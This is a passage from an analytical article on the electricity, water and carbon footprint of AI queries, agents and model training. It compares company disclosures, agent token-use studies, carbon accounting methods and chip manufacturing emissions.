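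The lack of token counts is a bigger obstacle to using the result. The median prompt uses 864 joules, enough to generate about 410 output tokens at Epoch AI's 2.1 joules per token, or about 230 at the 3.7 joules implied by the Microsoft study. Without token counts, nobody can tell whether Google's systems are unusually efficient or its users' prompts are unusually short. Mytton pointed out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper doesn't precisely define a prompt either. It also doesn't name the model that sets the median.

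Google has an obvious interest in a low number, and Vahdat and Dean acknowledge that no independent third party has verified the data. Still, the result is in line with outside estimates for ordinary chat, and the published formulas let critics see what it leaves out. Elsworth and colleagues suggest that it is lower than many benchmarks because they measured real use, open models may be less efficient than Google's, and a large service can fill its batches. This is believable because the benchmarks vary so much. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, two of them differ by a factor of six, from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per prompt.

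### OpenAI's single number

In "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay on his personal blog, Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 millilitres) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not name a model, list the equipment he counted or say what kind of average he meant. If it is a mean, long answers raise it, whereas they barely affect Google's median, so OpenAI's typical query could well use less electricity than Google's.

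Altman's numbers work out to about 0.95 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, close to the 1.1 litres that Google's figures give. OpenAI therefore probably counted only the water used for cooling at its data centres, as Google did, but this doesn't show whether the 0.34 Wh includes idle machines.

In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed the figure as a correction to much higher estimates in the media, but listed details that were missing. Without them, the figure isn't enough to determine whether ChatGPT uses more electricity per query than Gemini.

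### Mistral's life cycle assessment

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) assesses one model, Mistral Large 2, and an answer of fixed length. The model has 123 billion parameters, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*. The consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, ADEME, worked on the assessment, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

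A 400-token answer from Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, causes 1.14 gCO2e of emissions and consumes 45 millilitres of water. It also depletes mineral resources equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony, which life cycle assessments use as a common unit for metals. These figures include electricity for processors and cooling, and the manufacture of the hardware. They exclude the user's device and the training of the model, for which Mistral reports a separate total.

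Mistral calls the study a first approximation. No reliable life cycle inventory exists for GPUs, so the team had to estimate the impact of making them, which is a significant part of the total. The company found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so its result for Large 2 would be too high for a small model and too low for a much larger one.

Mistral's result is hard to check because the electricity figure is missing. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity on a grid at 400 gCO2e/kWh, the answer would have used 2.85 Wh, nearly twelve times Google's median. Part of the emissions came from manufacturing, which would lower that estimate, but a cleaner grid would raise it. Willison (2026) still considered Mistral's report the best data available, but complained that it didn't separate training energy from inference energy.

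### Why the three don't compare

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | "Average" query | 400-token answer |
| Model | Not named | Not named | Mistral Large 2 |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not published |
| Emissions | 0.03 gCO2e | Not published | 1.14 gCO2e |
| Water | 0.26 mL, cooling only | 0.32 mL, scope not given | 45 mL, including manufacture |
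| Outside review | None | None reported | Two consultancies |

No row of the table has three figures that measure the same thing. Mistral's reported emissions per answer are 38 times Google's, but Google uses market-based accounting, which credits it for buying clean energy, while Mistral uses the emissions of the local grids. The models probably also differ in size, and the answers may differ in length. The ratio therefore can't show which company runs its models more efficiently.

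Google and OpenAI both report electricity per query, but Google's figure is a median and OpenAI's is an average that the company doesn't explain. The figures differ by 0.10 Wh, which a different kind of average or a different PUE could account for. Google's median prompt would use about 0.34 Wh in a data centre with the average PUE from the survey.

### What companies have added in 2026

Google has not updated its measurement. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, April 2026) still gave the figure for May 2025. According to a newsletter article, The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the company's environmental report, published in June, repeats the improvement in the median prompt up to May 2025. The article also reports that Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025 and its water consumption 34%. Those totals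 cover everything Google does, so they can't be used to check a low figure per prompt, but grid operators must meet the rising demand even if the median falls.

Other developers have published less. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (29 May 2026) lists only two AI developers that report the footprint of their models, Google and Mistral. Microsoft's researchers have modelled the energy a query uses but have not released meter readings from the company's services, and Meta's disclosures for Llama concern training.

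Stock market listings have not yet supplied the missing data. As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, Raimonde and Maxwell reported. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, revised its listing documents to name water scarcity as a business risk but did not address emissions. A Californian law, SB 261, would have required large companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but the appeals court that let the state's emissions reporting go ahead in November also halted SB 261, according to *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision* (Mirza, 2026).

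Anthropic has hired the carbon accounting company Watershed to measure its footprint and advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting, while OpenAI is working with its data centre partners on its Californian report. These efforts should produce company totals. To give a figure per query, the companies would also have to publish the mean energy for each model, the number of tokens behind it and the equipment they counted. Google has made the most detailed disclosure to date, but it has published only part of this information.

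## Reasoning models and agents

Google and OpenAI both report energy per prompt, but the computing a prompt requires can vary widely. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are often much longer than the answer, and providers usually hide most of them. Agents call a model repeatedly and process the whole conversation again each time. With a reasoning model or an agent, the same prompt can therefore require ten or a thousand times as many tokens, even if the reply looks much the same.

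### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning token uses as much energy as any other output token. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 joules per token, writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer raises the query's energy use from 0.3 to 3.2 Wh, though the visible answer may look no different.

The most direct test of this effect comes from AI Energy Score, an open-model benchmark led by Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov. For each task, it runs 1,000 prompts through a model one at a time on Nvidia H100 chips, repeats the run ten times, and averages the GPUs' energy use. The second version, from December 2025, added a reasoning task. Fortune (2025) reported that models that reasoned used on average 30 times as much energy as models that could not reason or had reasoning switched off. Bloomberg's version of the story, *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025),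 gives 100 times, but the project's own figure is 30.

The leaderboard of AI Energy Score also covers OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss, at three settings for how much they reason:

| GPU energy per query | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.1 Wh | 4.1 Wh | 5.5 Wh |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.3 Wh | 6.6 Wh | 8.5 Wh |

Changing the setting on the smaller model raises its energy use almost fivefold. A user of a chatbot that picks the setting automatically could not tell which one applied.

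The average of 30 covers a very wide range. Five small models are on the leaderboard for both ordinary text generation and reasoning, and their energy per query is between 46 and about 700 times higher for reasoning. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, used only 4% more than the ordinary version on the same reasoning task. Part of the spread comes from the baseline. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 0.018 Wh (66 joules) per text-generation query, enough to run an H100 at full power for about a tenth of a second, so its replies must have been very short. The multiple would be smaller if the baseline were a chatbot's usual reply of a few hundred tokens.

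The watt-hours in the table are also a poor guide to commercial services, since the benchmark gives each prompt its own chip, which raises the result, and meters only the GPU, which lowers it. Estimates for commercial services still show the same pattern. Oviedo and colleagues modelled a long query as using more than ten times the 0.31 Wh of their standard query, and Jegham and colleagues estimated about 29 Wh for long prompts to the most demanding models.

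### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent works in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a test, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model in a new call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and all the earlier results.

If the first call contains S tokens and each step adds k more, then over N calls the model reads

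total input = N × S + k × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

An agent rereads its earlier steps on every call, so the tokens it reads from those steps grow roughly with the square of the number of calls. Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and adds 1,000 per step. It reads 756,000 tokens over 24 calls and about 2.1 million over 48, nearly three times as many.

Providers avoid most of the repeated computation with prompt caching, which works only when a new call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. An agent that changes something near the start of its prompt, such as a timestamp, loses the benefit for everything after it. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of agents that use caching badly, notes that caching can cut the price of repeated input to about a tenth.

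*Re-Reading Is Not Free* examines how context built up over ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cached context per call grew 5.3-fold over a session, from about 70,000 tokens to 372,000, but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Most of what the model re-read was left over from earlier tasks, so a trivial request late in the day could use more tokens than a hard one in the morning.

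Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested this on a larger scale. They ran an agent with eight different models on 500 real software problems, four times each. A task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and most of them were input. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of the same problem differed 30-fold. Human experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty only weakly predicted the tokens it took. The models were no better at predicting their own use, and nearly always guessed too low.

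The extra tokens didn't improve the results either. Accuracy peaked at intermediate token use, and in the runs that used the most tokens, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. An energy figure per agent query therefore depends partly on chance. A figure per completed task would be more meaningful, but it would have to include the energy used in failed attempts.

Bai and colleagues counted tokens rather than energy. An agent that uses a thousand times as many tokens doesn't necessarily use a thousand times as much energy. Most of its tokens are cached input, so converting tokens to energy requires knowing how much energy cached input uses.

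### Couch's median session

Claude Code saves a log of every session on the user's computer, including the token counts that Anthropic reports for each call, so users have to estimate only the energy per token. Couch (2026), a software developer, estimates the energy use of his own sessions this way in a January blog post, *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. His median session used 592,439 tokens over 24 calls, five for messages he typed and 19 for the results of tool calls.

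To convert these to energy, he began with Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o uses 40 Wh to read 100,000 tokens and write about 530. He assumed that an output token uses five times the energy of an input token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for it:

energy per million input tokens = 40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 390 Wh

Anthropic's prices then gave him the rest:

| Type of token | Price relative to fresh input | Energy per million tokens |
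|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1 | 390 Wh |
| Input written to the cache | 1.25 | 490 Wh |
| Input re-read from the cache | 0.1 | 39 Wh |
| Output | 5 | 1,950 Wh |

With these rates, the median session uses 41 Wh, or about 8 Wh per typed message.

Couch calls this napkin math and describes the price assumption as "pretty silly", since prices reflect business strategy as well as costs. He also deliberately chose the most pessimistic starting point. If he had used Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token input, every rate would be about half as high and his estimate for the session would be 21 Wh.

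Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, suggested checking Couch's estimate against Anthropic's power use. On a median day Couch used about 1,300 Wh and $17.50 worth of tokens. At the same energy per dollar, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year would imply 85 megawatts for inference, and Josh You thought the company was using at least 80. Because 80 is a minimum, this is decent evidence that Couch's estimate isn't far too high, but it could still be too low.

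### Hausfather's eight weeks

*The real energy use of agentic AI*, which Skeptical Science republished from The Climate Brink in August 2026, reports a much larger set of logs. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code from 31 May to 25 July. These prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, and used 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cached reads, and 0.4% were output.

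Hausfather estimates that the 1,138 prompts used about 170 kWh (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt (60 to 290). This is within the range of 50 to 500 Wh that the carbon accounting company Watershed gives for an agent task. At the usual figure for a chat prompt, the same number of prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

Some news reports got the unit wrong, including Fast Company, which put Hausfather's median prompt at "around 150 kilowatt-hour". That is a thousand times too high and would supply an average American home for about five days. The figure is also a mean, not a median, because he divided his total by the number of prompts, and his largest jobs pull it up. He got his headline comparison, that one of his prompts uses 600 times the energy of a chat prompt, by dividing this mean by Google's median. The multiple would probably be smaller against a mean for Gemini, which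 Google hasn't published.

Token counts from these logs can be too high or too low. Claude Code writes several lines for one reply and repeats the full token count on each, so adding up every line would have overstated Hausfather's tokens by a factor of about 2.2. The main log gives too low a count when an agent delegates work to subagents, which are separate copies with their own context. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* found that this log records only a subagent's final call and misses nine-tenths of that subagent's tokens, although correcting this raised the energy estimate by only 5%.

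The table sets the two cases beside the engineer's ten weeks of work:

| | Couch, median session | Hausfather, eight weeks | *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 24 | over 14,000 | 3,829 |
| Tokens | 0.59 million | 3.2 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Estimated energy | 41 Wh | 170 kWh | 248 kWh |
| Per typed prompt | 8 Wh | 150 Wh | 250 Wh |
| Per million tokens | 69 Wh | 53 Wh | 250 Wh |

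Couch's and Hausfather's energy estimates differ by a factor of 18 per prompt but only 1.3 per million tokens, so almost the whole gap comes from how the two people work. Hausfather's median session had over a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, many of them from subagents analysing large datasets. The third estimate is much higher per million tokens because it converts cached tokens to energy differently.

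Couch and Hausfather are both heavy users, so their cases don't show what a typical customer's agent uses. Couch usually runs two or three agents at once, and Hausfather places himself well into the tail of the usage distribution. The engineer's logs aren't representative either, because the researchers hand-picked the larger projects.

### What re-reading costs

Hausfather's central estimate assumes that re-reading a cached token uses 10% of the energy of processing a fresh one, because that is the ratio of their prices. His lower and upper bounds assume 1% and 25%. Across the three estimates, the total rises almost linearly, by about 11 kWh per percentage point, and everything other than re-reading uses about 60 kWh. Re-reading therefore accounts for about 110 of the 170 kWh in the central estimate. He describes his three conversion methods as independent, but two of them also assume the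 10% ratio, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

A fixed percentage can't be exactly right, because caching removes the prefill but the model still has to read the cache during decode. The energy used for that reading depends on the length of the context multiplied by the length of the reply.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* models a typical call with about 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. Reading the cache takes 3.7 Wh, and processing the same tokens afresh would add 9.3 Wh of prefill, so cached input uses 28% as much energy as fresh input. The figure would be about 9% for a 100-token reply and about half for a 1,000-token reply. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, reach a similar result with a formula fitted to measurements of 13 open models. They estimate that, without caching, a typical agent request uses 13 times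 as much energy as an ordinary one, and that with caching it uses 4.8 times as much.

Measurements on running agents give lower numbers. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, metered the GPUs while open models from Alibaba's Qwen family fixed software bugs, and worked out by regression how much energy each type of token added. Cached input used between 4% and 8% of the energy of fresh input, depending on the model and chip. Applying each ratio to Hausfather's tokens gives:

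| Energy of cached input relative to fresh | Source of the ratio | Hausfather's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | His lower bound | 70 kWh |
| 4% to 8% | Measured on open models | 100 to 150 kWh |
| 10% | Prices | 170 kWh |
| 25% | His upper bound | 330 kWh |
| 28% | Modelled for a typical call | 360 kWh |

The measurements deserve more weight than the models, but they may be slightly low. Cho and colleagues assign a fixed amount of energy to each cached token, so their regression probably counts some of the energy for reading the cache as output energy. The 28% is probably too high, because the researchers fitted the model to requests of about 500 tokens and then applied it to contexts hundreds of times longer. They concede that their results lie towards the high end of the plausible range. If reading the cache took only the energy an H100 uses to stream data from memory, their estimate for the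 whole ten weeks would fall by a factor of 3.2, and the 28% would drop to roughly 9%. The 10% taken from a price list is therefore a reasonable guess for agents that write short replies.

The other price ratios are less reliable. Cho and colleagues found that an output token used 30 to 100 times the energy of a fresh input token, whereas Couch assumed five times. HyperAgent, a system in which several agents work together, processed fewer tokens than a single agent on the same problems but used more than twice the energy, because its agents wrote more. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) metered agents on three kinds of hardware and found that no multi-agent set-up used the least energy in any of 15 combinations of task and machine.

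The ratio also changes with the number of users. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) measured two small models with batches of 2 to 256 requests. As the batches grew, the energy per input token stayed the same, while the energy per output token fell steeply. A busy commercial service could therefore have a ratio much closer to Couch's five than a laboratory server does.

A rough version of the estimate can use the measured rates instead of prices. Of the two Qwen models that Cho and colleagues tested, the one with more active parameters uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token. Multiplying its rates by 100 ÷ 27 adjusts them to the 100 billion active parameters that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. The rates also cover only the GPUs. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that GPU meters missed about 44% of a server's energy during agentic coding, partly because the GPUs sat nearly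 idle while the agent ran its tools, so the second adjustment is to multiply by 1.8.

| Joules per token | Couch, from prices | Measured, 27-billion model | Measured, after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1.4 | 0.034 | 0.23 |
| Cached input | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Output | 7.0 | 3.5 | 23 |

With the adjusted rates, Hausfather's eight weeks come to about 100 kWh, inside his range. But output accounts for about four-fifths of this total and re-reading for about a tenth, whereas re-reading accounts for nearly two-thirds of his own estimate. The price-based method seems to assign too much energy to input and too little to output, and the errors partly cancel.

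Even 100 kWh may be too high, because 23 joules per output token is a lot for a service with many users. At the 3.7 joules implied by Oviedo and colleagues' median for large commercial models, the total would be about 32 kWh, less than half of Hausfather's lower bound. That is 28 Wh per prompt, still over a hundred times Google's median.

Which account is right also affects how users can reduce energy use. If re-reading uses most of the energy, a good remedy is to start a new session for each task. This would cut the energy estimated in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* by up to 61%, minus whatever the agent uses to find lost information again. EcoLogits would show no saving from the same change because it bases its GPU estimate on output tokens alone. Its estimate for the engineer's ten weeks is 10 kWh (about 10 Wh per prompt) instead of 248 kWh. That is probably too low, since it ignores a billion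 tokens of context, but the per-prompt figure is still about 40 times Google's median for a chat prompt.

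## From electricity and hardware to emissions

To convert a query's electricity use into emissions, an analyst must choose an emissions rate for the electricity and decide how much of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware to include. Google's median Gemini prompt, which uses 0.24 Wh, is a good example because Google has also published emissions figures for its electricity and chips.

### Which power stations

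A grid's carbon intensity depends on which fuels its power stations use. France relies mostly on nuclear plants, and Luccioni and colleagues put its grid at 57 gCO2e/kWh in their study of BLOOM. On that grid, using 0.24 Wh emits 0.24 × 57 ÷ 1,000 = 0.014 gCO2e.

Analysts disagree on the emission factor even for one country in one year. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) used 90 g/kWh for France in 2022 in *More than Carbon*, their life cycle study of Nvidia's A100 GPU. That factor would put the prompt's emissions at 0.022 grams. The researchers think the lower factor leaves out electricity lost in transmission and the power France trades with its neighbours. Some factors also include emissions from extracting and transporting fuel, while others count only emissions from burning it.

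National averages can hide even bigger differences within a country. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) calculates a separate figure for Quebec because a cloud region called "Canada (Central)" has its data centre there. Quebec's grid runs almost entirely on hydropower and emits 26.5 g/kWh, compared with a Canadian average of 174. Worldwide, emissions per token in that paper vary up to nine times between regions and twelve times between small and large classes of model, so the grid matters almost as much as the choice of model. All these figures use averages over a whole grid, and the power plant that responds to extra demand may be cleaner or dirtier than the average.

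Some data centres burn gas on site and take little or nothing from the grid. Sustainable AI Group uses 640 g/kWh for such "behind-the-meter" generation, and its dashboard applies that figure by default. At that rate, the Gemini prompt would emit 0.15 grams. Applying the dashboard's default PUE to the prompt's computing energy as well raises this to about 0.20 grams. The 640 g/kWh figure is a reasonable warning about emissions from gas-powered data centres, but a poor default for a service that uses grid electricity.

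### Two ways to count clean power

Google's electricity has two official average carbon intensities. The location-based figure is the average for the grids where its data centres are, and was 345 g/kWh in 2024. The market-based figure credits Google for the clean energy it buys, which lowered the 2024 figure by 251 g/kWh to 94 g/kWh. Both methods come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the emissions accounting standard most companies follow.

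| Electricity supply | gCO2e/kWh | Emissions from 0.24 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| French grid, lower estimate | 57 | 0.014 g |
| Google in 2024, market-based | 94 | 0.023 g |
| Google in 2024, location-based | 345 | 0.083 g |
| Gas burned on site | 640 | 0.15 g |

Google's published figure of 0.03 gCO2e per prompt uses market-based accounting. It includes 0.023 grams for electricity and 0.010 for everything else, mostly hardware manufacturing. With location-based accounting, the total would be about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

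The location-based method follows the physical electricity supply. A company can lower its figure only by using less electricity, moving to a cleaner grid or waiting for its grid to improve, so the method allows a fair comparison between two models or two chips. Its weakness is that a company gets almost no credit for paying for a new wind farm, which changes the grid average only slightly. The market-based method credits the purchase, but it can show rapid progress when the grids themselves have barely changed. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's market-based intensity fell by 30%, from 135 to 94 g/kWh, but its location-based intensity fell by only 6%, from 366 to 345 g/kWh.

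Much of the dispute is about which clean energy purchases should count. Under the present rules, a company can match its electricity use with clean energy generated at any time in the same year and across a very large area. The United States and Canada count as one market, so certificates from an Arizona solar farm in June can cancel the reported emissions of an Ontario data centre on a December night. Some companies buy the certificates without buying any of the electricity.

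The proposed remedy is hourly matching, which gives credit only for clean power generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the consumption. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that hourly matching would put Google's 2023 intensity at 212 g/kWh, compared with 135 under the market-based method and 366 under the location-based one. At those intensities, using 0.24 Wh causes emissions of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.09 grams respectively. They also cite power-system modelling studies in which hourly, local matching cut grid emissions more than annual matching did, even when companies matched only part of their demand.

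Schneider and colleagues work for Google, which has had an hourly matching goal since 2020 and mostly signs long-term contracts for clean power, so stricter rules would hurt some of its competitors more. But the rules would also raise Google's intensity by 57%, which makes the argument more credible. Cooper Elsworth, the paper's corresponding author, later led the Gemini study, which still reports a prompt's emissions only on the market-based method. It also gives the location-based intensity, so readers can convert the figure themselves.

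The choice between location-based and market-based accounting doesn't change what power stations emit, and a company that publishes one figure should publish the other. The location-based figure is more useful for comparing queries, because the market-based one also depends on how much the company spends on clean energy. Clean energy contracts do less to lower a company's reported emissions if it generates its own power from gas. Emissions from generators it owns count as direct emissions, and the market-based credit applies only to electricity it buys.

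### Spreading a chip's manufacture over its life

Falk and colleagues spread a chip's embodied emissions over the hours in which the chip is assigned to a job:

embodied emissions per hour of use = emissions to make, ship and dispose of the chip ÷ (service life in hours × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of the chip's life it spends running jobs. Dividing by the hours of use assigns idle time to those jobs, whereas the rule used by Fernandez and colleagues does not.

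To find the numerator, Falk and colleagues took apart an A100. They dissolved the packaging of its components in hot acid to measure the silicon inside, then ground up the parts and analysed which metals they contained. Making the card emits 127.6 kg of CO2e, of which the main chip and its memory account for about 82%. Air freight and disposal bring the total to 141 kg. They assumed a life of three years and full utilisation, and the other rows below apply their formula to different assumptions:

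| Service life | Utilisation | Embodied emissions per hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 16.1 g |
| 3 years | 50% | 10.7 g |
| 3 years | 100% | 5.4 g |
| 4 years | 100% | 4.0 g |
| 6 years | 85% | 3.2 g |

The last row uses the assumptions Luccioni and colleagues made for BLOOM. They put the A100 at 150 kg, so almost all of the difference in emissions per hour between the two studies comes from the assumed lifetime and utilisation.

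An A100 running at its rated 400 watts on the French grid, at 90 g/kWh, causes 36 grams of electricity emissions an hour. Embodied emissions from the hardware add 5.4 grams an hour, or 13% of the total. On Iowa's grid, which relies far more on fossil fuel, the embodied share is about 3%.

If an idle A100 draws 85 watts, as Falk and colleagues assume, halving its utilisation doubles the embodied emissions per hour of use but raises the electricity per hour of use by only 21%. Operators therefore have a reason to keep chips busy, although the heat from constant heavy use may shorten the chips' lives and cancel part of the gain.

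Counting only carbon understates manufacturing's effect on the environment. For an A100 on the French grid, manufacturing causes over 99% of the chip's cancer-related toxicity, mostly because of the copper in its heatsink.

### Google's study of its own chips

Schneider and colleagues had the manufacturer's design data and power readings from a whole fleet in service, which most life cycle analysts lack. They covered five generations of Google's TPUs and counted the chips, the host computers and a share of the data centre building, but not the racks or network equipment. They assumed a six-year life. The embodied emissions ranged from 386 to 1,101 kg per chip.

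Newer chips do far more work, so the study divides each chip's emissions by the arithmetic it performs. The result, in grams per 10^18 operations, is called compute carbon intensity:

| Chip and year | Embodied | Electricity, market-based | Electricity, location-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i, 2020 | 114 g | 346 g | 929 g |
| TPU v5e, 2023 | 103 g | 295 g | 793 g |
| TPU v6e (Trillium), 2024 | 38 g | 118 g | 316 g |
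| TPU v4, 2020 | 79 g | 263 g | 709 g |
| TPU v5p, 2023 | 58 g | 225 g | 605 g |

The first three chips are general-purpose, and the last two are built for training large models. In both groups the newer chips emit less per operation, even though making most of them produces more emissions. Trillium's peak speed was 4.7 times that of TPU v5e, while its manufacturing emissions per chip were 1.8 times as high, mainly because its host computer has three times the memory.

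Epoch AI estimated that a 500-token GPT-4o answer takes about 10^14 operations, a ten-thousandth of the unit in the table. At the market-based rate, that answer would cause 0.028 grams of emissions on TPU v5p and 0.016 on Trillium, close to Google's figure for a Gemini prompt. These rates are likely to be too low for chat, because they are averages for everything the chips do, including training, which probably keeps the arithmetic units busier than decode does.

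Allocating embodied emissions by the time a prompt occupies the hardware gives a better check on Google's 0.010 grams. Trillium's 692 kg of embodied emissions, spread over six years, come to 0.0037 grams per second. The chip and its share of the host draw about 272 watts on average, so they would take 2.9 seconds to use the 0.22 Wh that Google's computers use for the median prompt. Embodied emissions over that time are 0.011 grams. The same calculation for TPU v5p gives 0.008 grams. Elsworth and colleagues took their hardware emissions from Schneider's study, so this confirms how they did the calculation but doesn't independently test the embodied emissions per chip.

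### Newer chips and an unsettled number

Estimates of hardware emissions are uncertain. TPU v4 and the A100 both date from 2020 and use the same generation of manufacturing technology, but Google's figure for making and transporting a TPU v4 is 366 kg, 2.6 times the 141 kg for an A100 from manufacture to disposal. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which outside reviewers checked, gives a similarly low figure of 1,312 kg for a board of eight H100s, or 164 kg per GPU. That figure covers emissions only up to the factory gate and excludes the rest of the server. Some of the gap may come from differences in what each estimate includes, and some from the databases each team used for semiconductor factories. Falk and colleagues also warn that their own estimate for the A100's power-supply components is probably too low.

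For the newer B200 board, Nvidia reports manufacturing emissions of 2,274 kg CO2e, or 284 kg per GPU, 73% more than for the H100. Memory accounts for 49% of the total, up from 42% for the H100. The B200 board's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 2.25 times that of the H100 board, so its manufacturing emissions per operation at full speed are about 23% lower.

Google's latest chip, Ironwood, continues the trend, with electricity emissions per operation about 3.7 times lower than TPU v5p's and embodied emissions about 3.8 times lower (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). The comparison uses the same carbon intensity for both chips, so the differences come from the hardware and how Google uses it.

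Changes in the carbon intensity of electricity affect comparisons over time. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, report that between October 2024 and January 2026 total emissions per operation fell by 20% for Trillium, to 125 grams, and by 43% for TPU v5e, to 228 grams. They attribute the TPU v5e fall to a 72% rise in utilisation. But the earlier figures use Google's market-based intensity for 2023, and the later ones use the much lower intensity for 2024. With the 2024 intensity, the earlier Trillium figure drops from 156 to about 120 grams, so the change in intensity is enough to explain the whole improvement. It also explains about half of the fall for TPU v5e. Higher utilisation could well explain the rest.

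### Why cleaner electricity makes hardware matter more

A chip's manufacturing emissions are fixed before it reaches the data centre. Cleaner electricity reduces only the other part of the total, so the embodied share grows even if nothing about the chip changes. The figures for one Trillium chip over six years, with 692 kg of embodied emissions in every case, show how far it can go:

| Electricity accounting | Electricity emissions | Embodied share of total |
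|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 5,759 kg | 11% |
| Hourly matching | 3,305 kg | 17% |
| Market-based | 2,141 kg | 24% |
| Hourly matching, 90% clean power everywhere | 509 kg | 58% |

The last row is a hypothetical case that Schneider and colleagues based on Google's cleanest regions. If the factories that make the chips also ran on 90% clean power, the embodied share would fall back to about half.

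For the median Gemini prompt, the 0.010 grams from hardware are about 6% of total emissions with on-site gas, 11% with the location-based average, 31% with the market-based one and 42% with the French grid. Hardware can therefore be a minor part or nearly half of a prompt's footprint, depending on the carbon intensity assumed for the electricity. Ironwood's embodied share also rises, from 8% with location-based accounting to 23% with market-based.

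These percentages also depend on the six-year life. If Trillium lasted only three years, its market-based share would rise from 24% to about 37%, because the chip and host would serve queries for half as long, while the building would later house other machines.

Llopis-Garcia estimates much lower shares for a mid-sized model on Nvidia H100 servers with the world-average grid, at 2.8% for the server hardware and 1.3% for building the data centre. The low Nvidia manufacturing figures could explain much of the difference from Google's 11%. Until the two companies' estimates agree better, about 3% to 11% is a fair range for the embodied share on an ordinary grid.

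Company reports are a poor source for estimating manufacturing's share of a query's emissions. Manufacturing made up about 32% of Google's corporate emissions in 2023, compared with about 25% in the life cycle study, even though the company total includes many things unrelated to AI. Corporate accounting counts all the emissions from making a machine in the year it is bought, so a company that is building quickly reports a high share for hardware, regardless of the emissions its queries cause.

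The balance between electricity and hardware emissions also determines whether replacing an old chip reduces total emissions. Running a TPU v5e that Google already owns causes 295 grams of market-based electricity emissions per 10^18 operations. Making and running a Trillium causes 156 grams, so replacing the old chip nearly halves emissions if the new one is as busy as the rest of the fleet. At 31 g/kWh, the average in Google's cleanest regions, the old chip would cause 67 grams and the new one 65, so replacing it would reduce emissions by almost nothing.

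## How much carbon it takes to train a model

Google and Mistral leave training out of their figures for a single prompt, so anyone who wants to include it needs a training total for the whole model. Developers rarely publish one, so the usual approach is to estimate it by converting the number of arithmetic operations in the training run to electricity, then to carbon.

### From operations to tonnes

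Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Answering takes two, as in Epoch AI's GPT-4o estimate, and training takes three times as many because the chips also have to work back through the layers to calculate how to change each parameter. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, applied this rule to a family of Arabic models. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 150 billion tokens using A100 chips:

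6 × 13 billion × 150 billion ≈ 1.17 × 10^22 operations

1.17 × 10^22 ÷ 10^14 operations per second per chip ≈ 32,500 chip-hours

32,500 hours × (400 W for the chip + 70 W for its share of the host) × PUE of 1.5 ≈ 22.9 MWh

The speed in the second line has to be the speed the chips achieve, not their rated peak, and it has to count the same operations as the first line. Noor's chips performed about 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second in total, but the rule counts only 10^14 of them. Dividing by the higher figure would make the energy estimate a third too low.

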